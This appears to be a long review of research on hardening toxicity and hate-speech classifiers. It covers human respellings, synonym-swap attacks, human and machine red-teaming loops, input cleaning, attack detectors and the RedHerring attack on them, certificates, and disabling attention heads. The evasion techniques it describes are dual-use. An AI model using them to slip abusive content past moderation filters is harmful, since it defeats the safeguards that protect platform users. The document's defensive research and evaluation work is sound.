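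People stretch words ("diiirty"), hyphenate them, put capitals in the middle or spell them as they sound. ANTHRO collects such respellings instead of inventing its own. It gives each word a code that keeps the first letters and turns the remaining consonants into digits according to their sound, so that "republican" and "republikan" share a code. It treats two words as versions of each other if they share a code and differ by only a few letters. ANTHRO gathered more than 600,000 respellings from 18 million sentences.

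A BERT classifier trained on these was 3% to 14% more precise than Perspective on toxic comments with human respellings. Comparing it with the same BERT classifier before hardening would better measure the effect of the training, since Perspective differs in many other ways. Two of the researchers later helped build a test set of respellings by real users of several platforms. *NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2023) found that these respellings still fooled BERT, RoBERTa and Perspective. A team that has trained a classifier on program-generated typos can use a collection like this to test whether it also handles the respellings people use.

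### Imitating human attackers

People also write new insults from scratch, and they learn from each other's successes. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues, 2023), a Google study, tested whether machine-made examples help defend a classifier against texts that people wrote to fool it.

Sinha and colleagues' main test used ANLI, a benchmark for inference. A classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. For example, given the premise "The film lasts 95 minutes", the hypothesis "The film lasts over two hours" is a contradiction. Crowdworkers wrote hypotheses to fool a classifier over three rounds, facing a stronger classifier each time. Sinha and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on the human attacks from round one and on machine-made examples derived from them, then tested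 it on all three rounds.

Two generators were built on T5, a language model. T5 was about as good at the task as the BERT classifier, so any improvement would have to come from the examples rather than from a more capable model.

Direct imitation (DI) fine-tunes T5 on the human attacks. Given a premise and the true label, the model learns to produce the hypothesis a person wrote for them. It then generates up to 100 new hypotheses for each premise.

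Imitation with controlled exploration (ICE) adds a small classifier that reads T5's internal activations and estimates whether the text so far fits the intended label. After each new token, the program adjusts T5 in ten small steps to reduce

classifier loss + λ × reconstruction loss.

The first term pushes the text towards the right label, the second keeps it close to what the person wrote, and λ sets the balance between them. In practice, ICE mostly recombines phrases. For example, it combined a hypothesis about the population of Nassau County with one about the Crystal Mountain Resort to make a new one about the population of Crystal Mountain.

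| Added to the human attacks from round one | Accuracy, round one | Round two | Round three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler examples | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| BERT-Attack examples | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| DI examples | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| ICE examples | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

Guessing among three answers gives about 33% accuracy, so training only on human attacks from round one left the classifier no better than chance on the later rounds. Imitating those attacks raised accuracy to 6 to 10 points above chance. The human examples were essential to this gain. When DI and ICE imitated ordinary inference data instead, accuracy on the later rounds was between 28% and 34%.

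Adding ICE examples to the training data produced this gain but lowered accuracy on two collections of ordinary inference questions, from 82% to 75% on one and from 77% to 66% on the other.

DI still helped on later rounds when its generator had only about 1,000 human attacks to imitate, though with 500 the gain disappeared on round two. A team with only 1,000 examples shouldn't expect the same result, because the test reduced only the generator's data, and the classifier had already trained on all 16,946 human attacks.

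The hate speech test is more relevant to moderation, but its results are weaker. Sinha and colleagues measured AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random hateful text above a random harmless one. ICE raised AUC from 0.78 to 0.80 on one later round of human attacks and from 0.77 to 0.79 on the next. The standard errors over three training runs were 0.024 and 0.018, so chance could easily produce gains of this size. DI raised AUC from 0.76 to 0.84 on the round it had imitated but did not help on later ones. TextFooler and BERT-Attack examples made no clear difference on later rounds.

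No person attacked the new classifiers. The later rounds were fixed sets of texts written against other models, and a person attacking a classifier trained with ICE might find weaknesses that those texts don't expose.

### Which examples are worth training on

Teams usually choose an attack for its success rate or for the share of its examples that are correctly labeled. Sinha and colleagues found that neither measure predicted which examples would help defend a classifier against human attackers.

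| Examples | Correct labels | Success rate against the round-one classifier | Accuracy on round two after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 51% | 98% | 27.9% |
| DI | 39% | 87% | 39.1% |
| ICE | 78% | 88% | 43.4% |

Of these three attacks, the one that fooled the classifier most often gave the least useful examples, and the evidence for this is clear enough. The evidence on labels is much weaker because it depends on DI having fewer correct labels than TextFooler. The researchers rated only 100 examples from each, and the 12-point difference is less than two standard errors. ICE had by far the most correct labels and was best on the first two rounds. None of the correlations that the paper reports is statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few methods to compare. These results are a reason not to choose an attack by its success rate, but they don't justify skipping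 label checks.

### Why TextFooler helped in one study and hurt in the other

Dyrmishi and colleagues found that training on TextFooler's attacks nearly quadrupled the share of tweets that withstood them. Sinha and colleagues found that training on TextFooler cut accuracy on human attacks from 44.1% to 24.1%. The first test used synonym swaps rather than human attacks, which could explain why the training didn't help against people, but not why it lowered accuracy so much.

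An appendix to the Google paper suggests a reason. After training on TextFooler examples, the classifier scored 13% and 7% on the two collections of ordinary inference questions, where guessing would score about 33%. Scores this far below chance mean that it had learned to give wrong answers systematically. The training had broken the model, so its poor score on human attacks is weak evidence about human attacks in particular. Dyrmishi and colleagues' classifier, by contrast, lost less than three points on ordinary tweets.

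Wrong labels probably contributed to the collapse. In inference, one word can change the answer, as when "some critics liked it" becomes "many critics liked it". TextFooler kept the label in only 51% of the inference examples, while readers in the earlier survey gave 86% of its altered reviews their original label. Swapping in a synonym is usually less likely to remove an insult than to change a logical relation. But wrong labels can't be the whole explanation, because DI had even more of them and its classifier didn't collapse.

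The studies suggest that training on synonym substitutions protects a classifier against such substitutions, including those generated by another program. They haven't shown that it protects a moderation model against human attackers, though the one test on hate speech gives no good evidence that it makes things worse.

### People attacking each new model

The human attacks in these tests come from a method that Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, adapted from contests in writing secure software. Their loop runs as follows:

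1. Train a classifier to detect offensive messages. They began with BERT and comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages.
2. Ask crowdworkers for messages that they consider offensive but the classifier marks as safe. Each worker could earn five points a round, with two tries for each point.
3. Retrain the classifier with the new messages, and some harmless ones, added.
4. Repeat with the new classifier as the target.

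Over three rounds of 1,000 messages, the average score fell from 4.56 points to 2.56 and then 1.6. Each round tested the current model with new attacks, which most studies of hardening do not do. From the second round on, a message also had to fool the original classifier, but this rule made little difference because fewer than 1% of messages fooled the new classifier but not the original.

The study also had a control group that wrote 3,000 offensive messages without a classifier to beat. This separates the effect of adversarial examples from the effect of having more data. The table gives F1 scores for the offensive category.

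| Training data | Wikipedia comments | Control group's messages | Messages written to fool a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments only | 83.3% | 68.1% | 0% |
| Plus the control group's messages | 82.1% | 88.0% | 41.8% |
| Plus messages written to fool a classifier | 78.0% | 83.7% | 67.6% |

The original classifier's F1 is zero by design, because that test set contains only messages that had fooled it. Training on more ordinary data raised F1 to 41.8%, and adding the adversarial messages raised it by another 26 points.

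The classifier also learned from the adversarial messages to recognize offensive language that contains no swear words. About 18% of the control group's messages contained profanity, compared with 1.2% in the last adversarial round, where people used more negation. In a hand-checked sample from the first adversarial round, figures of speech were also more common than in the control group's messages.

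On Wikipedia comments, shown in the first column, the hardened classifier caught 86% of offensive comments, up from 82%, but the share of its flags that were right fell from 85% to 71%. All the adversarial messages were offensive, and the harmless messages added to them came from friendly small talk, so the classifier saw few harmless messages with unusual wording. The same imbalance raised false flags in TaeBench.

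Dinan and colleagues then let workers reply within a conversation. Attacking became easier again, and the workers' average score rose to 2.89 against the best classifier so far. Three rounds of training on single messages had not prepared the classifier for insults that depend on the conversation. For example, "reading the menu doesnt count" is harmless alone but insulting after someone says they love to read. A version of BERT that received the conversation as a separate input reached an F1 of 66.4% on such replies, compared with 59.0% without the conversation.

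In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) applied the method to hate speech on a larger scale. Twenty trained annotators produced 41,255 entries in four rounds. The first classifier, a RoBERTa model, was trained on about 469,000 posts from 11 published datasets, yet it misclassified 54.7% of the first-round entries. The rate fell to 34.3% in the second round, 27.8% in the third and 27.7% in the fourth.

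These rates are harder to interpret than the workers' scores in the earlier study, because the task kept changing. From the second round on, half the entries were counterfactual edits, which annotators wrote without seeing how the classifier responded. That alone would lower the rate. But annotators also became more skilled, and in the last two rounds they modelled their entries on real hateful posts, which would raise it. The rate levelled off at the end, which could mean that the classifier had stopped improving or that it had kept pace with better attacks.

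Fixed tests give firmer evidence. On the fourth round's test set, the first classifier averaged an F1 of 60.9% and the last averaged 76.0%. Annotators who had not contributed to the training data wrote about half of each test set. Vidgen and colleagues introduced this rule after noticing that performance dropped substantially on entries from people whose writing the classifier hadn't seen. A classifier that has learned the habits of a few attackers may still miss attacks from new people on a platform.

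They also tested on HateCheck, a collection of 3,728 short test cases, where accuracy rose from 60% to 95%. Perspective scored 77%. The comparison somewhat overstates the new classifier's advantage, because annotators in the second round worked from a list of known weaknesses much like those HateCheck tests.

After the first round of new data, the classifier's accuracy fell to 67% on HateCheck's harmless cases and reached 91% on the hateful ones. After the last round, it was 93% on harmless cases and 95% on hateful ones. Nearly two thirds of the first round's entries were hateful, whereas later rounds were evenly balanced and included many counterfactual edits. Vidgen and colleagues didn't test the effect of this balance separately, but the pattern is what TaeBench's results would suggest.

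### Helping the human attacker, or replacing one

Attacks written by people are expensive to collect. Vidgen and colleagues paid annotators £16 an hour over four months, trained them at length and had other people check the entries. Each successful attack also takes longer to produce as the classifier improves.

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at the nonprofit Redwood Research wanted a classifier that would catch every story continuation in which a character gets hurt. They paid contractors to write injuries that it would miss, and gave them a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score. Clicking a word brought up replacements from a masked language model, sorted by how far each lowered the score. RECAST helps authors in a very similar way, but for the opposite purpose.

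Training on the contractors' texts made the classifier about twice as hard to fool:

| | Time per success, original classifier | Time per success, hardened classifier |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The protection also held against people working without the tool, so it wasn't limited to attacks the tool suggested. Before and after hardening, each classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries in ordinary stories. But the researchers had set thresholds so strict that every version rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, which no platform could accept for comments. And when the researchers used the tool themselves, with tactics that differed from the contractors', they found plain descriptions of injuries that the hardened classifier missed.

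They also tried to replace the human attacker. Fine-tuning a language model to attack the classifier didn't work, so they had GPT-3 paraphrase the contractors' texts and kept only the paraphrases that the classifier classified as harmless. When people labelled the 12,514 results, only 21% contained an injury. The filter had also kept paraphrases that had lost the injury, which the classifier was right to call harmless. A moderation team would have the same problem if it collected language-model rewrites of insults and assumed that the ones that passed its classifier were still insults.

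Language models have since become much better at attacking classifiers. ARHOCD was trained partly on TREPAT's rewrites but tested only against automated attacks. The obvious extension of Dinan and colleagues' loop would be to have a language model attack each retrained classifier, have people check the labels, and bring in human attackers at the end to find what the model had missed. The label check is essential because TREPAT tends to soften insults into euphemisms, which can change the correct label.

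### Edits that pass the filter but are still rude

As a by-product, an editing tool could supply human-written examples, such as the rude edits that got past the classifier in the RECAST study by Wright and colleagues. A platform with such a tool could save the edits that pass, have people label them and add them to the training data.

If authors accepted the suggestion "childish", for example, the platform would discover the toy classifier's mistake without anyone searching for it.

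The number of examples needn't be an obstacle. By the estimate given earlier, Twitter's six-week experiment with prompts produced about 8,400 replies with disguised swear words, nearly three times as many as Dinan and colleagues used. Not all of them will have got past the classifier, though.

Wright and colleagues used their edits to evaluate the classifier but didn't retrain it. They built a form into RECAST for reporting mistakes and proposed retraining on the reports. But an author will report a wrong flag and has no reason to report an insult that got through, so the form would collect wrong flags rather than missed insults. The contractors' texts in the study by Ziegler and colleagues are a close precedent for training on edits made with a tool, except that the contractors were paid to fool the classifier. A platform could train on its own edit logs without announcing it, so the published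 literature can't rule out that one has.

People who use an editing tool differ from the abusers a platform most needs to stop. Most of them want to be heard and are willing to soften their words, so any rudeness left in their edits is likely to be mild. RECAST's participants were even less like those abusers, because they were paid to edit other people's comments. A classifier trained on such edits might learn to catch mild insults such as "childish" without learning anything about how determined abusers write.

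The suggestions narrow the data. If thousands of authors choose from the same 30 candidates, the records will repeat the same few words. Vidgen and colleagues had a similar problem when annotators reused one sentence pattern, changing only the group's name. The classifier learned the pattern easily, and the researchers banned it.

Wrong flags distort the data in a different way, because people whose dialect the classifier misreads will have to edit their texts more often than others, and many of those texts will have been harmless from the start. The edited versions belong in the training data too, labelled as harmless, for the same reason as the altered harmless texts in TaeBench.

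The platform can't infer an edited comment's true label from the flag on the original. Ziegler's contractors were asked to submit only texts they believed contained an injury, but other people found one in only 46% of the texts written by hand for training and 62% of those made with the tool. Commenters who are trying to be polite will produce harmless text more often than these contractors did. Suppose 40% of the edits that pass are still rude. To find 1,000 rude examples, a team would have to label 2,500 of these edits, which takes 12,500 judgements if five people rate each one.

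An author who accepts help with a comment hasn't agreed to help build the filter, and may object to doing so. The annotators in the studies above knew what their work was for and were paid for it. The platform would also be storing drafts that people chose not to publish. It can delete each draft once the author posts, because adversarial training needs only the final text and its true label.

It should still ask for permission separately, and the tool should work the same way for those who refuse. Asking makes the selection problem worse, because someone using the tool to get insults past the filter is unlikely to volunteer the results. Keeping the practice secret would preserve those records, but authors who found out, including the honest ones the tool was meant for, would have good reason to stop using it.

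### How to test the proposal

The studies above supply most of an experiment:

1. Recruit people to edit their own flagged comments, with their consent, and give half of them the tool and half a plain text box. Raters who can't see the classifier's scores label every edit that passes.
2. Train five classifiers from the same starting point. Each gets 1,000 toxic examples from a single source: edits made with the tool, edits made without it, a program such as TextFooler, paid attackers, or ordinary toxic comments. Each also gets 1,000 harmless examples, from the same source where possible.
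3. Bring in new attackers who took no part in the earlier steps. Assign each of them at random to one classifier a day without saying which, as Ziegler and colleagues did, and have other people label what they write.
4. Compare how often they succeed within a fixed number of tries, and how many unaltered harmless posts each classifier flags, with separate figures for dialect.

The ordinary comments are included because extra data helps on its own, as Dinan and colleagues found with their control group. If attackers succeed in 30% of attempts against that classifier, an experiment needs about 290 attempts per classifier for an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 20%. In practice it would need more, because attempts by the same person tend to be similar.

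Only half the attackers should have the editing tool. If training on tool-made edits protects only against people who use the tool, the platform has merely corrected its own list of suggestions, which it could do more cheaply by having raters check the list. If the protection extends to people writing unaided, the method should still be compared with using paid attackers, whose examples cost more to collect but raise none of the same objections about consent.

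## Defences to use alongside adversarial training

Adversarial training changes how a classifier handles altered text. A platform can also clean each text before classifying it, look for signs that someone has altered it, prove that certain alterations can't change the decision, or switch off the part of the model that an attack exploits.

### Cleaning the input

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, contains many variants of the same letter, such as full-width and ornamental forms. People read them as the same letter, but a classifier receives different tokens. Unicode normalisation converts most of these variants to the ordinary letter. It doesn't change a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin one, because the two are different letters, so a platform needs a separate table of lookalikes. The platform also needs a rule for invisible characters like those in the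 phishing campaign that Microsoft observed. Deleting all of them would damage legitimate text, since Persian spelling requires one and many emoji depend on another.

Deobfuscation finds disguised words and restores their plain spelling. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018), in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, used it to repair comments before sending them to Perspective. Their filter starts from a list of toxic words and searches each comment for approximate matches, allowing for lookalike symbols, stray punctuation and repeated letters. It replaces each match with the plain word, so "Your argument is st.upid" becomes "Your argument is stupid".

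They took 24 rude comments from Perspective's website and generated 1,000 lightly disguised and 1,000 heavily disguised versions of each. Without the filter, the average score fell below 0.5 for 18 of the 24 comments under light disguise and 22 under heavy disguise. With the filter, the average stayed within 0.03 of the original score for 21 comments under light disguise and 20 under heavy disguise. Processing took about twice as long with the filter.

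The test favoured the filter, because the word list came from the same 24 comments and the disguises were kinds the filter already handled. The filter can't restore a word that isn't on the list. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano left some disguises, such as transposed letters, for later work.

A spelling corrector needs no list of insults, but it can mistake an insult for a typo and replace it with a harmless word. Li, Du and colleagues (2020), in *TextShield*, tested two Chinese correctors by running each on comments before a toxicity classifier. Both replaced some toxic words this way, and accuracy on unaltered comments fell from 88% to 84% with one and 85% with the other. The correctors barely helped on comments that real users had disguised.

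Chinese gives evaders more options than English. They can replace a character with one that looks or sounds like it, split it into its parts, or write its pronunciation in Latin letters. TextShield deals with this in two stages:

1. A translation model turns disguised Chinese into plain Chinese. It learns from two million pairs of altered and original sentences for each task.
2. The classifier then receives three descriptions of every character: how people use it, what it looks like (from a small picture of the character) and how it sounds.

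The researchers attacked the whole system, including the cleaning stages, so the attack could search for weaknesses in the defence. Against a convolutional network that detects abuse, the attack success rate fell from 86.0% to 21.9%. The translation stage alone reduced it to 37.5%, and the descriptions of look and sound alone reduced it to 62.2%. Accuracy on clean text stayed within two percentage points of the original for every version that used both stages. The attack made the same six kinds of alteration as the training pairs, so a test on 2,000 abusive texts disguised by real users is stronger evidence. On those with at most one alteration, accuracy rose from 49% to 92%.

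The translation model removed more than 60% of the symbols users inserted, but it corrected fewer than 20% of the sound-alike characters in abusive texts. The classifier often classified the texts correctly anyway, because correcting one or two words can be enough.

| Alteration | Cleaning that can undo it | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Ornamental or full-width letters | Unicode normalisation | Very little |
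| Lookalike letters, digits and stray symbols | Table of lookalikes or deobfuscation filter | Symbols missing from the table and words missing from the list |
| Typos such as "stupdi" | Spelling corrector | Typos that form another real word |
| Sound-alike spellings | Translation model, in some cases | Most of those in TextShield's test |
| Synonyms such as "daft" | None | All |
| Rephrased passages and added innocent text | None | All |

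Cleaning can alter unusual spellings that are often neither errors nor disguises. A corrector trained on standard English may replace a dialect word or an unfamiliar surname with the nearest word in its dictionary. If it also strips accents, the Spanish "año" (year) becomes "ano" (anus). Approximate matching can also find insults in harmless words. In 1996, AOL's filter turned away residents of the English town of Scunthorpe because its name contains a swear word, and a filter that tolerates extra letters will produce more such matches. Neither of the two studies measured these errors. A platform can limit the harm by scoring both the original and the cleaned text, and sending a comment for human review when only the cleaned version is flagged. It should also test the cleaner on unaltered dialect posts and a list of names before using it.

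### Detecting altered texts

Cleaning can't undo synonym substitutions, but it may be possible to detect them. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) found that TextFooler, PWWS and other attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones.

The FGWS detector tries to undo an attack's word substitutions by replacing each rare word in a text with a more common word of similar meaning. It then scores the text again and reports an attack if the classifier's confidence in its first decision falls by more than a set amount. In one example, the PWWS attack had changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", which a RoBERTa classifier rated unfavourable. FGWS changed the two words back to "smart" and "sweet", and the classifier was again 99.9% confident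 that the review was favourable.

FGWS caught 76% of the successful PWWS attacks on IMDB reviews, with false alarms on 9% of unaltered reviews. Those rates look better in a test where half the texts are altered than they would on a platform where few are. If 1% of a million posts were altered, FGWS would catch about 7,600 of the 10,000 altered posts and raise about 92,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in 13 would be genuine.

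WDR, the detector that Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, describe, ignores word frequency. It measures how much the decision depends on each word. The program hides one word at a time and computes

WDR(*w*) = score of the chosen category − highest score of any other category,

using the classifier's raw scores, before it converts them to the range from 0 to 1. A negative value means that the decision changes when the word disappears. In an unfavourable review containing "the worst trash", the value was 6.89 with every word in place and still 3.43 without "worst". An attack changed the phrase to "the tough trash" and "sick joke" to "silly joke", and the classifier took the review for a favourable one. Hiding "tough" then gave −3.64 and hiding "silly" gave −2.75. A small second classifier learns to recognise such patterns from a sorted list of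 the values.

A WDR detector trained only on PWWS attacks reached an F1 of 92% on those attacks and 94% on TextFooler's, both on long IMDB reviews. On single-sentence reviews altered by PWWS, F1 fell to 74%. Even in an unaltered short text, one word may decide the classifier's output. For example, hiding "stupid" in "Your argument is stupid" lowers the toy classifier's score from 0.88 to 0.45. Unaltered short comments, which make up much of what platforms moderate, can therefore look like attacks. WDR also has to query the classifier once for every word.

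*On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection* (Gao, Dou and colleagues, 2023) presents UAPAD, which checks how close a text is to the boundary between two decisions. Attacks that stop as soon as the decision changes leave the altered text just past that boundary. UAPAD adds one fixed set of numbers, calculated in advance, to the numbers that represent the text. If this small change alters the decision, UAPAD reports an attack.

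The second classification can run in parallel with the first, so checking 1,500 short reviews took 3.58 seconds, compared with 3.42 for classification alone. Against TextFooler, UAPAD's accuracy was 84% on short film reviews and 96% on news items. These figures fell to 81% and 89% when the test also included failed attacks, which is closer to what a platform receives. But honest borderline comments also lie near the decision boundary, and an attacker who kept editing after the decision changed could move the text away from it.

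*RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) tested all three detectors against a different kind of attack, which makes the detector flag a text that the classifier still labels correctly. The aim is to make moderators waste time and stop trusting the detector. Detection accuracy fell by an average of 61 points for FGWS, 39 for WDR and 36 for UAPAD, according to the paper's summary, although the UAPAD figure is 39 in its detailed results. The texts were film reviews and news, and no one has reported the same test on toxic comments.

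Three people then judged whether texts were under attack, with access to the classifier's and the detector's verdicts. They agreed with the detector on 87% of unaltered texts, 67% of those altered by PWWS and 41% of those altered by RedHerring. The paper counts the RedHerring alarms as false, even though a program had altered the texts. Whether they count as false makes little difference to a moderator, because either way the alarm leads to a review that changes nothing.

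Ignoring the alarm when the classifier is very confident partly solves this problem. On news items, a confidence cut-off of about 0.9 raised FGWS's accuracy on RedHerring texts from 35% to 83%, but lowered its detection of PWWS attacks from 97% to 89%. Retraining WDR on RedHerring texts helped much less, adding between 5 and 9 points. Given these error rates, it is reasonable to use alarms to decide which posts a moderator reads first, but an alarm is a poor reason to remove a post automatically.

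### Proving that synonyms can't change the decision

A certificate is a proof that no permitted combination of word replacements changes the classifier's decision. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because a different search might still find a combination that does. There are too many combinations to check one by one, so *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia et al., 2019) uses interval bounds, which track the lowest and highest value that each number inside the model could take across all of them.

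In "Your argument is stupid", let the permitted replacements for "argument" be "point", with a weight of −0.5, and "claim", with −0.1. The only replacement for "stupid" is "daft", with its weight of 0.9. The lowest possible sum is

0.1 − 0.5 + 0 + 0.9 = 0.5,

which gives a score of 0.62. This is below the threshold of 0.8, so there is no certificate. If hardening raises the weight of "daft" to 1.9, the lowest sum is 1.5 and the lowest score 0.82. One addition has now proved that the classifier flags all six versions.

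The toy classifier only adds weights, so its bounds are exact. A neural network has many layers, and the bounds get looser with each one. Suppose a layer computes two numbers, 2 and 0 for "stupid" and 0 and 2 for "daft". Their sum is 2 for both words. The interval method uses only the fact that each number lies between 0 and 2, so it bounds the sum between 0 and 4. If the classifier flags sums above 1.5, the proof fails even though the classifier would flag both words.

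Jia and colleagues therefore included the worst loss that the bounds allow in their training objective, so that the models would learn to keep the bounds tight. On IMDB, robust accuracy against a search for word combinations that fool the model reached 75%, compared with 8% after ordinary training and 35% after training on randomly altered reviews. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) extended the method to changed characters. It also found that adversarial training left weaknesses that only an exhaustive check revealed.

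These networks were small, and in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), interval bounds became too loose to use on BERT. Another family of methods avoids this problem by classifying many random variants of a text and taking a vote. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) notes that this kind of certificate can apply to any model, including those that split words into pieces.

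Random masking is one way to produce the variants. Take a comment of ten words and classify copies that each show only three of them. Any one word appears in 30% of the copies, so changing it can alter at most 30% of the votes. If 85% of all possible copies get the label "rude", at least 55% still do after any single replacement, and the majority stands. Two changed words appear in

1 − (56/120) = 53%

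of the copies, because 56 of the 120 possible choices of three words avoid both. The guaranteed share drops to 32%, and the certificate no longer holds.

Masking protects against any replacement word, listed or not, but only for a small number of changes. It also suits long abusive passages better than single insults. If "stupid" is the only rude word in the comment, 70% of the copies don't contain it, and the vote will probably be wrong even if nobody has altered the text. On longer texts, the platform can classify only a sample of the copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty. Methods that vote over random synonyms also lose accuracy. *Causal Intervention* reports that one of them, SAFER, reduced clean accuracy from 96% to 82%.

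A recent method, from Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, limits how sharply the classifier's output can respond to a change in the numbers that represent a word. Training penalises both the slope of the output and its curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes. If δ is the change in the input, the paper proves that

|*F*(*x′*) − *F*(*x*)| ≤ Σ *M*ⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σ *T*ⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|,

where *M* is the largest slope anywhere and *T* the largest curvature. With a single input number, a slope limit of 0.5, a curvature limit of 0.4 and a change of 1, the output can move by at most 0.7. But a slope that never exceeds 0.5 already limits the movement to 0.5, so the curvature term only loosens the bound. Any benefit has to come from the smoother classifier that the training produces.

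The paper reports "certified robust accuracy" of up to 90.7%. That figure is the share of 1,000 correctly classified texts that withstood a search attack, so it doesn't rule out success with combinations that the attack didn't try. It also excludes texts that the classifier got wrong before any attack. On a task that sorts questions by topic, the training lowered a convolutional network's clean accuracy from 72.6% to 63.3%. Robust accuracy over all texts was therefore about 57%, compared with 49% for an earlier method that penalised only the slope. This is a gain of 8 points, whereas the paper reports 23. On IMDB reviews, the same calculation gives 73% for the new method and 76% for the old one. Bouri and colleagues tested only convolutional and recurrent networks, so the results may not apply to the models that platforms use now.

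Even a perfect certificate for synonyms covers only the replacements on its list. The toy classifier's certificate doesn't cover "childish", a misspelling or an added sentence, and evaders aren't limited to the list. Bouri and colleagues say it is often unrealistic to assume that a defender knows the attacker's synonyms. A longer list isn't automatically better, since a wrong entry such as "mistaken" does the same harm as a wrong label in adversarial training.

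### Switching off vulnerable parts of the model

Models such as BERT contain many attention heads, units that each combine information from different words in their own way. BERT and RoBERTa each have 144 in their standard sizes. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga looked for the heads that make a toxicity classifier easy to fool. They collected texts that a white-box attack had successfully altered to fool the classifier, set the output of one head at a time to zero, and checked whether the classifier's error on those texts went down.

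Switching off a single attention head raised a RoBERTa classifier's accuracy on altered Jigsaw comments from 0.2% to 70.6%. For BERT, the gain was 50.5 percentage points. Llama Guard 2, a much larger model with 1,024 heads, gained 37.3 points on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups. For BERT and RoBERTa, heads chosen using half of the altered texts worked about as well on the other half.

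The next table compares switching off two heads with data augmentation, which here meant retraining on one altered text for every three unaltered ones.

| Classifier and texts | Altered texts right, heads off | Altered texts right, augmentation | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy, heads off | Clean accuracy, augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 66.0% | 65.8% | 94.9% | 94.7% | 88.7% |
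| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 73.1% | 59.1% | 94.5% | 93.9% | 83.6% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 29.1% | 45.3% | 82.3% | 81.4% | 82.9% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 29.8% | 58.9% | 86.2% | 85.5% | 86.5% |

Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute the difference to how the classifiers work. On Jigsaw, the decision depends largely on one head, which the attack exploits, so removing that head undoes most of the damage. Classifying ToxiGen's subtler statements requires many heads, and no single head is responsible for the damage, so retraining can adjust many heads slightly without harming any that the classifier relies on. In support of this, switching off the most important head lowered RoBERTa's score by 11.6 points on a balanced set of unaltered Jigsaw comments and by only 0.5 on ToxiGen.

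A simpler explanation for much of the Jigsaw result is that switching off heads makes the model label more comments harmless. The paper reports that this lowers the score on unattacked comments by at most 0.6 points, but only 7.9% of the comments in that test were toxic. When 90% were toxic, switching off two heads lowered RoBERTa's score by 36.9 points. The paper's results for different mixtures of toxic and harmless comments imply that, with the heads off, RoBERTa would miss about 41 more of every 100 unattacked toxic comments. It would correctly classify about 97 of every 100 harmless comments that the attack had made look toxic, but almost none of the toxic comments that the attack had made look harmless. BERT shows the same pattern.

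On Jigsaw, then, the head mainly detects toxicity, and removing it makes the classifier call nearly everything harmless. This corrects wrong flags but doesn't help catch disguised insults, which matter most to a moderation team. On ToxiGen the gain is smaller but more useful. By the same calculation, RoBERTa catches about 40 of every 100 disguised toxic statements and BERT about 13. Nobody has measured how much accuracy Llama Guard 2 loses on unaltered text. The study also measured the gains on stored altered texts, which tends to overstate robustness.

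The effect varied with the group mentioned in the text. With two attention heads turned off, BERT's accuracy on altered Jigsaw comments rose by 50 points for those mentioning Black people, 58 for White people and 90 for Hindus, though the last figure is based on fewer than 30 comments. On ToxiGen, accuracy on statements about Native Americans rose by more than 40 points with either classifier, while the smallest gain, for statements about Chinese people, was under 10. This method could improve overall accuracy while leaving some groups nearly as exposed as before, so a team trying it needs to check results for each group, separating toxic from harmless texts.

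## Testing a moderation model before and after hardening

To find out whether a defence works, a team has to compare the model before and after the change under the same conditions. The following order keeps the comparison fair:

1. Fix the threshold, or the rule for setting it, and describe the attacker: what they can see, how many queries they get and which changes they may make. Record the model's version.
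2. Run the original model on unaltered posts, and count missed violations and false flags separately.
3. Attack the original model. Record the queries used and the share of words changed as well as the success rate.
4. Harden the model. Also retrain a control copy on the original data alone, with a new random seed.
5. Repeat step 2 with both new models, then attack each of them afresh.
6. Add kinds of attack that played no part in the training, and texts that people wrote to get past a filter.
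7. Have people label a sample of the successful altered texts, using the rating procedure described earlier, and correct the success rates.
8. Report misses and false flags separately for each dialect and each group that posts mention.

### What one extra point of false flags costs

A test should use the same threshold that triggers action on the platform. In their second trial on Nextdoor, Grüning and Katsaros hid content that scored 0.70 or above, but counted what users wrote as offensive if it scored 0.60 or above. Someone who tested that filter at 0.60 would count posts scoring between 0.60 and 0.70 as hidden, even though the filter left them up.

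Hardening can also shift all of a model's scores, so the same threshold may flag more posts of every kind, which would make the hardened model look more robust. To rule this out, the team can set each model's threshold so that it flags the same share of innocent posts, say 1%, and compare how many violations each model catches.

The share of innocent posts that a model flags matters because most posts are innocent. If a platform gets a million posts a day and 1% break the rules, there are 10,000 violations and 990,000 innocent posts. Raising the false positive rate by one percentage point then flags 9,900 more innocent posts every day, nearly as many as there are violations.

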